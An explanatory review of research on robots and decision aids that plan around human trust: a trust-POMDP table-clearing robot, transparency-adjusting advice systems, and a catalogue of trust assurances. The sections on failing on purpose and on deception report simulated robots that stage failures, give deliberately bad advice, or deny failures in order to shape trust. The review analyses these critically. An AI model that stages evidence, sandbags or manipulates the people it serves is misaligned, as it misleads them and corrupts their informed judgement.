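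The robot's software, the trust-POMDP, is a POMDP in which the hidden quantity is the person's trust. It predicts how each possible move would change that trust and what the person would do next, and chooses the moves with the highest expected reward. Unlike Xu's drone, the robot has no fixed rule for responding to a loss of trust.

### The decision about the wine glass

The team scores points for each object the robot clears and loses points if the robot drops the can or the glass. The team scores 0 for an object the person moves, because the robot is meant to save the person effort.

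If b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, letting it try for the glass is worth 3b − 9(1 − b) points on average, or 12b − 9. That is positive only if b is above 0.75. People don't apply such a threshold exactly, so Chen and colleagues turn the expected reward into a probability, using the same S-shaped curve as OPTIMo:

probability of letting the robot try = S(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)

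| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Belief needed | Chance of letting it try if b = 0.9 | Chance if b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | +1 | 0 | above 0 | 71% | 65% |
| Can | +2 | −4 | above 0.67 | 80% | 40% |
| Glass | +3 | −9 | above 0.75 | 86% | 14% |

The person's belief matters far more for the glass than for a bottle. Oddly, the formula also implies that someone who is certain the robot will succeed still takes the bottle away 27% of the time, but the glass only 5%, because the bottle's small reward makes the choice closer to a tie.

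### One number for the whole history

A person's decision could depend on everything they have seen the robot do, and the number of possible histories grows too fast for a planner to handle. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the history matters only through its effect on trust, a single number from 1 to 7. Trust determines belief through another S-shaped curve:

b = S(γ × trust + η)

The coefficients γ and η differ between objects, so the same level of trust can go with a strong belief about bottles and a weak one about the glass. After each move, trust changes according to a linear rule with normally distributed error:

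new trust = α × old trust + β + error

Each combination of object and outcome has its own α and β. The three kinds of object and three possible outcomes (the robot succeeds, the robot fails, or the person steps in) make nine combinations.

An example with invented coefficients shows why the order of the objects matters. Suppose γ = 0.8 and η = −2.6 for the glass, and α = 0.9 and β = 0.7 after a success with a bottle. A person with a trust of 4 has a belief of 0.65 about the glass and will let the robot try for it 22% of the time, so going for the glass first earns 0.67 points on average. If the robot first moves three bottles without interruption, trust rises to 4.3, 4.57 and then 4.81. The person will then let it try for the glass 58% of the time, which raises the average for the glass to 1.74 points.

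The real planner does this calculation with a probability for each of the seven trust levels, and revises those probabilities when the person steps in or doesn't. Like the convoy vehicle's planner, it may choose a move partly to learn about the person's trust. The solver works out the best move in advance for every possible set of probabilities. It can handle about nine objects, according to an estimate in the journal version of the paper, and larger tasks would need a planner that looks ahead only from the current situation.

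### How much trust improves the predictions

To estimate the coefficients, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people online and kept the data from 222 of them. Each person watched videos of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to step in, saw the result, and answered Muir's questionnaire about their trust. The robot always succeeded in one session of data collection and often failed in the other. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and people with high trust lost more of it when the robot failed. When people stepped in, their trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

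The researchers also fitted a simpler model in which the belief about each object never changes. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts people's choices, was −156.40 for the simpler model and −153.37 for the one with trust. Higher is better, so including trust improved the fit, but only slightly. The data are about 21 times as likely under the model with trust, but that model needs at least three more coefficients. A common correction, the Akaike information criterion, subtracts one point for each coefficient, which would cancel practically all of the three-point advantage.

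The figures may not cover the robot's failures either, because *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the earlier conference paper, has the same two log-likelihoods and used only the session without failures.

### Two experiments with people

Chen and colleagues then compared the trust-POMDP robot with a "myopic" robot that used the simpler model. The myopic robot went for the most valuable objects first: the glass, then the can, then the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Both robots always succeeded if the person let them try. People answered the trust questionnaire as before, but the robot did not use their answers.

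| | Online, with videos | Laboratory, with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Difference in team score | F(1, 199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1, 18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Cohen's d | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Interventions on the can | 54% lower | 100% lower |
| Interventions on the glass | 31% lower | 71% lower |

Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored higher in both experiments. The effect was larger in the laboratory, but its size there is uncertain because only ten people worked with each robot. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller online because some participants were not paying full attention and because a video is a poor substitute for a real robot.

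Average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots, although the method is supposed to work by building trust. The researchers explain this by saying that early successes raise trust more than later ones. The myopic robot's early successes with the glass and the can could therefore have made up for its extra interruptions. The timing of the glass probably matters as well. Even if trust rises at the same rate with both robots, people will interrupt less over the glass when the robot reaches for it in the fifth move instead of the first.

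The journal version accounts for the effect of early successes by fitting separate coefficients for the first two moves and the last three. With these coefficients, the robot moves the can second instead of fourth, because success with the can raises trust more if it comes early.

The experiments show that starting with low-risk objects works better than starting with the glass, but not that a robot has to estimate trust to choose that order. An engineer could have programmed a robot to follow a fixed order, with the bottles first and the glass last, and neither experiment included such a robot.

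### Failing on purpose

A fixed order would be less useful if the robot were bad at handling the glass. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try loses 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in, but someone with high trust probably won't. The planner's first solution was to reach for the glass immediately, while trust was still low.

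The researchers then allowed the robot to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now starts with the can to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, their trust is probably low, and the robot goes on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person lets it take the can, their trust is probably high. The robot then deliberately fails with the bottles, so that the person is likely to stop it when it reaches for the glass.

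The lower reward for bottles makes this strategy much easier to justify. Failing with three bottles loses the robot at most 0.9 points of reward, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that the person lets the robot try to clear the glass by about 12 percentage points. At the original reward, the chance would have to fall by 38 percentage points.

A robot that maximises trust instead reaches for the glass first, because the person will probably step in and never see it fail. If it does fail, it has less trust to lose this early. Over 10,000 simulated runs each, the robot that maximised reward averaged −1.36 points and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.65. The figures in the journal version are −1.33 and −1.67, with a Cohen's d of 0.1.

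That difference is small, and no people took part. The more important point is that a designer who rewards a robot for being trusted will get a robot that avoids being seen to fail, even when seeing it fail would help the person. If the robot never fails, the two goals lead to such similar behaviour that *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* relied on simulation to tell them apart.

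### Is it deception?

Chen and colleagues regard the deliberate failures as a way to calibrate trust. Their robot arm can't speak, so it can't warn anyone about the glass. They also doubt that a warning would be enough. In the journal version, they cite Tesla, which told customers not to trust its Autopilot too much. Drivers may ignore such a warning after thousands of miles without trouble.

Speech may be a better option than they suggest, since a robot that could say "please take the glass" might not need to drop any bottles. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with verbal communication for human-robot collaboration*, found that verbal commands were the most effective way for a robot to communicate its objectives, and that people who heard them still trusted it. Explanations worked less well because many participants doubted they were true.

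Deliberate failure is deceptive. The person sees what looks like an accident and wrongly concludes that the robot is clumsy with bottles. They are right to become warier about the glass, but they do so because of staged evidence. The model has only one number for trust, so it can't distinguish the mistaken belief about bottles from the justified caution about the glass, and lower trust counts as an improvement despite the mistake.

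Staging a failure can be legitimate if people know that failures are sometimes staged. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes that organisations deliberately impair an AI system to see whether its users notice. The investigators would assess the risks beforehand and correct any harm afterwards. The table-clearing robot's plan includes no such follow-up, so the person is left with the false belief. *Trust Calibration Through Intentional Errors* suggests using deliberate errors to reduce children's trust in robots. Overtrust is a real concern with children, but they are also less able than adults to consent to being misled.

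People who discover the trick may lose confidence in the robot's honesty as well as its skill. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, which would no longer hold after a discovery. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), a robot teased people by playfully withholding what it was handing over. They enjoyed this more than a plain handover and rated the robot as slightly more competent, but also as less reliable, transparent, benevolent and ethical. Someone who learned that a robot had secretly dropped things to influence them would probably react more strongly than people who recognised a joke, though this experiment didn't test that.

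*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) comes closest to a published objection. In its simulation, a robot scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear. If the robot assumes that a distrustful person will do the opposite of what it recommends, and it is rewarded only for the mission, it learns to give them bad advice on purpose. The person then does the right thing, but their trust falls further, which makes them more likely to do the opposite of the robot's advice next time. The robot doesn't do this if it assumes that distrustful people ignore its advice and use their own judgement.

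Their remedy is a bonus for actions that gain trust, worth about 30 points at the first site and almost nothing at the last. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus hardly affected the mission. When it started at 0.33, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the average mission score from −768 to −833. A follow-up, *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), lets the designer limit how much the bonus may reduce task reward.

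The objection only partly applies to the table-clearing robot. Guo and colleagues describe a robot that lowers trust below the level its abilities warrant, whereas the robot with the faulty grip lowers trust that is too high. A bonus for gaining trust would make the second robot less likely to correct overtrust. It could also encourage a different kind of dishonesty if the planner has the option of denying a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates that denial is the most effective way for a robot to avoid losing trust after a failure.

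There is some evidence that people change what they do when a robot deliberately performs poorly. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), Losey and Sadigh had people and a virtual robot balance a pendulum together. When the robot was designed to unbalance the pendulum at the start, people took a more active part, but the pendulum spent less time upright.

### Asking for help instead

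The planner has the robot drop bottles partly because the robot must try to pick up every object and can't openly leave the glass to the person. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) adds the option of asking for help to a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeds 97% of the time with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which have obstacles in the way. A success scores 3 points, a failure −4, an interruption 0, and asking the supervisor to collect the object 1.

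A model fitted to data from 33 people treats trust as either high or low. When the robot tried to clear a difficult object, people let it continue 94% of the time if their trust was high and 43% if it was low. The best policy was for the robot never to ask for help with easy objects, and to ask for help with difficult ones unless the probability of high trust was above about 0.73.

The reward for a single object explains that threshold. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object is worth 1.25 points on average (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4). Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth 1.18 points with high trust and 0.54 with low trust. Asking is worth 1 point, which equals the expected value of an attempt when the probability of high trust is 0.73. So the robot needs an estimate of trust to make this choice, but planning ahead to build trust adds almost nothing.

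In the model, asking for help with a hard object has an estimated 0.13 probability of restoring trust when it is low. But the uncertainty is 0.17, so the true probability could be zero.

In a test with 18 other people, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked for help (p = 0.0007). People also reported more trust in the robot that asked. Some of the benefit may come simply from asking. A comparison with a robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have helped test this.

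### What a single trust number misses

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number may not capture trust in a machine with several functions. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 32 people, who watched a household robot either pick up objects or find its way around a room. On a seven-point scale, people's trust in the robot for the task they had just watched differed by 0.28 points from their trust for another task of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their trust for a task of the other kind. Watching the robot also changed trust more for similar tasks, although some of the change carried over to the other kind.

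Representing trust as a single number is therefore a reasonable simplification for a robot that only picks things up. If the same robot also delivered drinks, a planner that used one number would overestimate how much dropping a bottle affects a person's trust in the robot's navigation. Soh and colleagues instead used a function that gives a level of trust for each task, based partly on how similar the tasks' descriptions are. Their model predicted people's trust in new tasks better than earlier models did.

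Like Guo and Yang's model, the planner assumes that the machine's abilities never change, so after a repair to its grip the robot would go on dropping bottles until someone updated the failure rate. The designers set the rewards by hand, and changing the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3 shows how much can depend on a single value. Unlike OPTIMo, the model uses the same coefficients for all participants. Fitting them required a questionnaire after every move, which would be tedious in a longer task. The experiments covered only this one table.

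Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023) later applied the method to driving in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*. They made the driver's trust a requirement of the car's task, rather than just a means to a reward. The car had to visit three junctions in order without trust falling to its lowest level. It also had to arrive with at least a 50% probability that the driver's trust was 6 or 7 out of 7. In a simulator study with 21 drivers, the planned routes met all the requirements 85% of the time, compared with 77.5% for the shortest routes.

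These requirements would be the same for a car that handled pedestrians badly. A designer who wanted calibrated trust would also have to set an upper limit and base both limits on how well the car drives.

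## A decision aid that changes how much it explains

A robot that only gives advice can't build trust by moving bottles, but it can choose how much to tell the person along with the advice. This may also be safer to adjust than physical behaviour. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) point out in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* that a machine that changes its physical behaviour to suit someone's trust must still guarantee safety, which complicates the planning. Changing the display leaves the machine's physical behaviour alone, but people need time and effort to read what it shows them.

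In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a controller that balances better decisions against this extra workload. It sets a simulated robot's transparency separately for each piece of advice.

### The robot and its three reports

In each mission, a participant searches 15 buildings, each with a 50% chance of containing gunmen. Before entering a building, they choose heavy or light armour. A search in heavy armour takes 7 seconds and is always safe. A search in light armour takes 3 seconds, but if there are gunmen, the participant is injured and loses another 20 seconds. The robot surveys the building first and recommends which armour to wear. It is right 70% of the time, and its errors are equally likely to be false alarms or missed gunmen.

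The robot can report at three levels of transparency:

- **Low:** whether it detected gunmen, and which armour it recommends.
- **Medium:** the same, plus a bar showing how much danger its sensors registered and the threshold for reporting gunmen.
- **High:** all of that, plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

A reading just below the threshold suggests that the robot's verdict was borderline. The images let the participant check the verdict, so they are more like a second source of evidence than an explanation of the robot's reasoning.

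### When good advice is not worth following

Suppose the robot recommends light armour. There is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour.

| Robot's advice | Chance of gunmen | Average cost of light armour | Average cost of heavy armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 30% | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
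| Heavy armour | 70% | 17 seconds | 7 seconds |

Without further evidence, the best plan is to ignore the robot and wear heavy armour every time, which takes 7 seconds per building, or 105 seconds for 15 buildings. Always following the robot's advice would take 120 seconds on average. Advice to wear light armour is worth following only if it is right more than 80% of the time, because at 80% the average time per building is 7 seconds (3 + 0.2 × 20), the same as with heavy armour.

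Someone with perfectly calibrated trust would therefore believe the robot is right 70% of the time, reject all its light-armour advice and accept all its heavy-armour advice. The participants could not have worked this out at the start, because nobody told them how often the robot was wrong.

Extra information is valuable here because it can identify buildings where light armour is safe. If the thermal images always did this correctly, the average time lost would fall from 7 seconds to 5. People reading real images would save less.

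### The trust-workload model

The controller uses a POMDP in which the person's trust and workload are hidden, and each is either low or high. Both can change with the current recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency, which is the only input the controller can choose. The controller observes whether the person complies and how long they take to respond. The model assumes that trust affects only compliance, that workload affects only response time, and that trust and workload don't affect each other.

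To collect data for the model, Akash and colleagues had 221 people complete three missions online, one at each level of transparency, in random order. They dropped 25 people who took more than about 40 seconds over at least one response, which suggested they were not paying attention. They then fitted a single model to the combined data from the remaining 196 people.

In this model, people start with an 87% chance of high trust and a 69% chance of high workload. High transparency was usually the level most likely to move someone from high trust to low. Low transparency was usually the least likely to restore trust once it was low, but it was the most likely to keep it high when the robot recommended light armour after being right about the previous building. So showing people more does not reliably raise their trust, and a display may be working well even if trust doesn't rise.

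When the robot recommended heavy armour, the probability of moving to high trust was above 91%. Akash and colleagues call this overtrust, because the robot was only 70% reliable. But heavy armour is the better choice every time the robot recommends it, so complying so often is not evidence of a mistake.

More transparency usually made people more likely to move from low to high workload. When workload was already high, however, medium transparency was better than low at reducing it, perhaps because a bare recommendation left people unsure what to do. In an earlier version of the model, high transparency was always likely to raise workload (Akash, Polson and colleagues, 2019, *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*).

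The average response takes 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state. Response time is a plausible sign of workload, and *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports a moderate correlation between the two. But even someone who finds the task easy takes longer to look at seven images than to read a single line of text, so the model may be counting some reading time as workload.

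### Does the model measure trust?

In the fitted model, a person with low trust rejects the advice 99.71% of the time, and a person with high trust accepts it 97.87% of the time. The software found the two hidden states that best explained the participants' choices, and the researchers named them "low trust" and "high trust". The participants never rated their own trust.

The link is so close that a single response almost settles which state the person is in. If high and low trust are equally likely beforehand, one rejection raises the probability of low trust to 98%, and one acceptance raises the probability of high trust to 99.7%. The controller would do almost as well using only the person's last response.

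The order of events in the model makes the name more doubtful. The robot gives its report, the trust state may change, and then the person answers. If the robot recommends light armour but a participant spots a gunman in one of the images and chooses heavy armour, the model almost certainly records a move to low trust, even if the participant's opinion of the robot hasn't changed. The finding that high transparency lowers trust may mean little more than that people who could check the advice rejected it more often.

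The best defence of the model is that its trust state depends on the past, which would be unnecessary if it were only a label for the current answer. The chance of high trust at one building depends on the state at the previous one and on whether the robot was right there, much as trust carried over between trials in the juice plant. Outside evidence also links reported trust to compliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people rated their trust in an AI assistant after every question. When their own answer to the next question differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer more often if their rating had been higher, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations are for averages at each level of trust, so the link for a single person's choice would be weaker.

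This defence is limited because a habit of accepting advice would also carry over from one building to the next, and people's behaviour can differ from their trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but reported trust did not differ between the two groups.

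A controller that only has to predict compliance may not need to model trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a method that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, then uses the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue. Jeevanandam and Jain's driving model, by contrast, represents trust and reliance separately.

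### Three controllers

The controller's reward combines two penalties, both measured in seconds:

reward = −ζ × time lost through the choice of armour − (1 − ζ) × response time

Akash and colleagues computed policies for three values of the weight ζ. A second lost through the choice of armour counts as much as one second of response time at 0.50, ten seconds at 0.91 and 19 seconds at 0.95. The participants' goal was to finish as fast as possible, which corresponds most closely to 0.50.

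With ζ = 0.50, the controller never shows the thermal images and mostly uses medium transparency. For example, when the robot recommends light armour, the controller adds the sensor bar if trust and workload are both probably high. It uses low transparency mainly when the robot recommends heavy armour, its previous advice was right, trust is probably high and workload is probably low. With the two larger weights, the controller shows the images when it estimates a very high probability that trust is high.

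The planning method is an approximation that assumes trust and workload will be known after the next step. The controller therefore never chooses a display in order to learn about the person, whereas the table-clearing robot could reach for the can for that purpose.

The reward formula also leaves out the main benefit of the images, which is that they can show a person whether the robot's advice is right. It calculates the chance of a correct decision from the advice and the person's trust, regardless of what the person has seen. In the formula, moving someone from high trust to low after light-armour advice therefore saves about 2 seconds, because they will probably wear heavy armour. But a person who would have followed the advice, and who can see from clear images whether it is right, saves up to 4.8 seconds (9 minus an average of 4.2). Moving from low to high workload adds about 2.3 seconds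 to the response, so the images can add time overall in the model when they would save time in practice. This may be part of the reason the controller with equal weights never shows them.

### Did the controller help?

Akash and colleagues tested the controllers in two further online studies, again with three missions per person in random order.

| Study | Participants kept | Missions |
|---|---|---|
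| First | 100 of 120 | ζ = 0.50; ζ = 0.95; always high transparency |
| Second | 97 of 104 | ζ = 0.91; always medium transparency; always high transparency |

They analysed the results together with those of the training study, which also covered fixed low transparency. The choice of policy significantly affected both the time lost through armour choices and the response times. Among the fixed settings, high transparency led to the best armour choices, while low and medium transparency led to faster responses. All three controllers fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The more weight a controller gave to armour choices, the closer its results came to those of fixed high transparency. The controller with ζ = 0.91 led to better armour choices but slower responses than fixed medium transparency.

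An engineer can therefore adjust the weight to favour accuracy or speed. It is much less clear whether the estimates of trust and workload contributed anything. Neither study included a robot that chose its transparency at random, which would probably also have produced results between those of low and high transparency. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) included a random control, giving one group a randomly chosen type of help with each question to separate the effect of variety from the effect of choosing well. The two robot studies could also usefully have tested a robot that showed the images whenever it recommended light armour, which is when they are most useful.

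An earlier experiment is more informative about what a controller should aim for. In the second part of *Improving Human-Machine Collaboration Through Transparency-based Feedback*, Akash, Reid and Jain (2019) tested two controllers on 81 people. One was rewarded only for high trust and low workload. The other was also penalized for wrong decisions, with a missed danger counting ten times as much as a false alarm. A search took 15 seconds in protective gear and 5 seconds without it, but an injury added two minutes. The robot was right 80% of the time, so following its advice to go without gear took 29 seconds on average, compared with 15 seconds in gear. This made following that advice an even worse choice than in the later study.

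People were injured less often with the controller that penalised wrong decisions than with the one designed to gain trust (p = 0.0017), although they responded more slowly. Neither compliance nor the number of correct decisions differed significantly between the two. Missions were shorter with both controllers than in a baseline with randomly chosen fixed transparency, but the baseline mission always came first, so practice could explain that improvement. The researchers randomised the order of the two controllers, so practice can't explain the difference in injuries between them.

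### Boxes around pedestrians

Akash, Jain and Misu applied the method to a simulated self-driving car that a driver supervises. The system provides transparency by showing coloured boxes around other cars and pedestrians. The controller infers trust from whether the driver takes over and workload from where the driver looks. In this version, trust and workload can affect each other. The data came from only ten people, and low trust led to a takeover with a probability of one.

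Unlike the armour controller, this one is rewarded directly for calibration. It gains a point when trust and the car's reliability are both high or both low, and loses one when they are mismatched. But when reliability is low, the computed policy turns the boxes on, even though in the fitted model they help keep trust high. Akash and colleagues sensibly argue that the boxes help drivers make an informed decision, but the reward does not measure how informed the decision is. They did not test the policy with drivers.

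### A warning only when someone relies too much

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) avoided estimating a level of trust. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes or checked the image themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but only 50% in a storm, when people could still be right at least 75% of the time. An on-screen gauge always showed the drone's current reliability.

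The software detected overtrust when someone repeatedly chose the drone while it was worse at the task than they were. It then gave one group a written warning: "This choice might not be a good idea." Other groups got a warning sign, a sound or a cartoon drone, and a control group got no warning.

Despite the gauge, the control group's share of manual inspections did not rise significantly in the storm (from 15% to 22%). With the written warning, the share rose from 17% to 63%. The group that received the warning also became better than the control group at telling potholes from clear road, although overall accuracy (72% against 60%) did not differ significantly. Of the 194 people who started, 78 steered off course and did not finish, so the results may not apply to less skilful users.

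The gauge and the written warning were both assurances, but only the warning clearly changed what people did. The software could time the warning correctly only because the researchers had set the drone's reliability and knew roughly how well people would do. In the field, the software would have to estimate both.

### Explanations timed by reported trust

Srinivasan and Thomason compared explanations that depended on people's reported trust with constant explanations and with none. Members of the public answered 30 science questions in a row, and doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

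The doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they rated their trust as high, compared with 8% when they rated it lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when they rated their trust as low, compared with 40% otherwise.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5. In a separate experiment, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Compared with no explanations, the supporting reasons cut wrongful rejections by 13% to 31% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons cut wrongful acceptances by 10% to 23% when trust was high. Always giving explanations helped less, and always giving supporting reasons made the doctors less accurate. A ten-second pause before the final choice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a false message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

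These results are better evidence for adapting to trust than the armour studies provide, but each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the assistant had to ask for a rating after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interaction history instead, using measures such as the AI's recent accuracy, but the estimates correlated with the ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. They were also poor at detecting the moments of low and high trust when the assistant should act.

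The method also raises an ethical problem because it shows doubtful users reasons to accept the AI's answer and confident users reasons to reject it. The supporting reasons appeared even when the answer was wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the assistant is modelling their trust. They also acknowledge that their thresholds do not account for whether the trust is justified. A trust rating of 9 may be reasonable if the AI is much better at the task than the user.

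## A catalogue of assurances for an autonomous convoy vehicle

The armour and driving controllers adjust a display to suit an estimate of the user's trust. A designer starting from scratch has many more options, including how the machine plans, how it moves and what it asks. Israelsen and Ahmed set out to catalogue those options, so they considered the machine first and then the person.

### The trust cycle

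Their framework is a loop they call the trust cycle. A user's trust affects how the user treats the machine, which affects what the machine does next. What the machine does and displays then raises or lowers the user's trust.

In the convoy example, a supervisor who trusts the vehicle may approve its plan for escaping the pursuer, while one who does not may demand another plan, or switch off the planner and drive by remote control. The supervisor can also question the vehicle's actions, make it more aggressive or more conservative, and report sightings of the pursuer to it.

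An assurance affects this behaviour only through trust. In an earlier version of the survey, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, Israelsen (2017) points out that changing a person's trust cannot force them to act. Removing the supervisor's override button would certainly increase reliance, but it would not be an assurance because the increase would not come through trust.

The supervisor has delegated the driving, and explaining every calculation would give much of the work back to the supervisor. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore argue that transparency should be more about whether the vehicle can do the job as the supervisor intends than about exactly how it does it.

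### Seven classes, from core function to raw readings

Israelsen and Ahmed order assurances by how much the machine's core functions depend on them. The vehicle would choose different routes without its learned caution, but it would drive the same way without a speedometer display. A designer has to plan for an assurance like learned caution from the start but can add a display late. A display's effect also depends much more on how the user interprets it, and Israelsen and Ahmed warn designers not to expect the same results from both kinds of assurance.

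They also suggest describing an assurance by the machine capability it comes from and the part of trust it targets. These parts are competence, predictability and situational normality, from McKnight and Chervany's typology. For instance, they describe gestures as a motion-predictability assurance. The other pairings in the table follow from their vehicle examples, but a designer could defend different ones, because most of the classes can affect all three parts of trust.

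| Class | What the designer builds | Likely pair on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Goals and learning methods that match what the user wants | Learning-competence |
| Interpretable models | Decision rules that a person can read directly | Planning-predictability |
| Human-like behaviour | Movements or speech that people already know how to interpret | Motion-predictability |
| User interaction | Ways for the machine to ask for help and use it | Perception-competence |
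| Self-assessment | Software that estimates the machine's own limits | Planning-competence |
| Information visualisation | Processed displays of results and uncertainty | Perception-situational normality |
| User assessment | Raw readings that the user interprets alone | Motion-competence |

**Value alignment.** The vehicle chooses the action with the highest utility, a score for how desirable an action is in a given situation. Its values are aligned if its utility function, U_A, approximately equals the user's, U_H, so that both rank the same action highest. Suppose a short road takes 10 minutes with a 10% chance of capture, and a long road takes 25 minutes with a 1% chance. If the vehicle loses one point per minute and 100 points for capture, its expected loss is 20 points on the short road and 26 on the long road, so it takes the short road. A supervisor who thinks capture is ten times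 worse would calculate losses of 110 and 35 and prefer the long road. The supervisor is right not to trust the planner, even though it has made no error.

Designers can have the vehicle learn the user's preferences, or learn to avoid disasters without first experiencing them. Kahn and colleagues, for example, had a vehicle learn to estimate its probability of collision and how uncertain that estimate was, and it slowed down when the risk was high. In Israelsen and Ahmed's example, a supervisor who has worked with older vehicles notices that the new one handles dangerous situations better and concludes that it is more competent. The frustration with Xu's slowest drone suggests that not everyone would react this way.

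**Interpretable models.** The designer could have the vehicle choose its moves with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. When the vehicle makes an unexpected turn, the supervisor can look up the branch it followed and find, for example, that the vehicle was poorly equipped for the turn they would have preferred. The tree is the actual decision process, whereas an explanation generated afterwards may not match what the software did. But trees become harder to read as they grow, and a supervisor who understands only part of one may draw the wrong conclusion.

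**Human-like behaviour.** At a junction, the vehicle starts towards road A, stops, and takes road B. The supervisor infers that road A was the preferred route but the vehicle could not use it. The idea comes from Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018). *Expressing Robot Incapability* describes how to calculate a motion as similar as possible to a successful attempt, within the robot's physical limits. Their user study supports the claim that such motions communicate both what the robot is trying to do and why it can't. A vehicle being pursued could lose valuable seconds by making this gesture.

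Acting like a person can also reduce trust. Wu and colleagues had people play a game in which they could risk coins on another player. People risked more when they believed the other player was an AI than when they believed it was human. Both players were AI, but the "human" one varied how long it took to move, and this inconsistency may have made people wary.

**User interaction.** The vehicle can ask the supervisor where the pursuer is, but each question interrupts them. Kaupp and Makarenko's robot asks only when the expected value of the answer is high enough. Suppose the vehicle loses 100 points for taking the pursuer's road and 5 points for interrupting the supervisor. If it is 80% sure that the pursuer is on the north road, taking the south road loses 20 points on average. Asking a supervisor who knows the answer saves those 20 points, so the question is worth the interruption. If the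 vehicle is 97% sure, asking saves only 3 points and is not worthwhile.

A supervisor who knows that the vehicle signals for help when it has a problem can relax while there is no signal. That is safe only if the vehicle detects its own problems, and it will miss some.

**Self-assessment.** Before setting out, the vehicle compares the road network with ones it has met before and estimates how close its approximate plan is likely to be to the best possible plan. This measure, called solver quality, is one part of machine self-confidence, a system's computed assessment of its own ability. The vehicle reports high confidence, and the supervisor takes this as a reason to trust the planner. However, if the vehicle's model of the pursuer is wrong, the plan may be poor even when solver quality is high.

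**Information visualisation.** Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "trust annunciator panel", whose indicators show how uncertainty in the sensors and the planner could affect the mission. The panel might show the supervisor that the current weather will do little harm, so they don't have to learn through experience how sensor noise relates to mission success. However, experts set the levels by judgement on a rating scale, which Israelsen criticises as lacking formal foundations.

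**User assessment.** The designer provides only a speedometer and a map position and leaves the supervisor to interpret them. If the speedometer shows a high speed while the vehicle stays in one place, a trained supervisor can tell that its wheels are probably spinning and send help. This approach is inexpensive and can work well with trained military or factory staff. It assumes that users can understand the machine well enough on their own and have similar abilities and experience. Buyers of a consumer product are unlikely to meet those conditions.

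### How a proof can reach the user

Hard assurances, such as formal proofs, are normally for certifiers, but Israelsen and Ahmed argue that users could see some of them too. Their main example is a hospital robot from Raman, Lignos and colleagues (2013), in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. Lignos, Raman and colleagues, in *Provably correct reactive control from natural language*, describe the full system, which works in four steps:

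1. The user types instructions in ordinary English.
2. The software translates them into linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually be true. "Don't go to the hallway" becomes a rule that the robot is never in the hallway. "Go to the hallway" becomes a requirement that it eventually has a record of having been there.
3. An algorithm searches for a controller that meets every requirement, whatever happens in the environment, as long as the environment satisfies the stated assumptions.
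4. If no such controller exists, the software looks for a minimal set of conflicting requirements and traces them back to the user's sentences.

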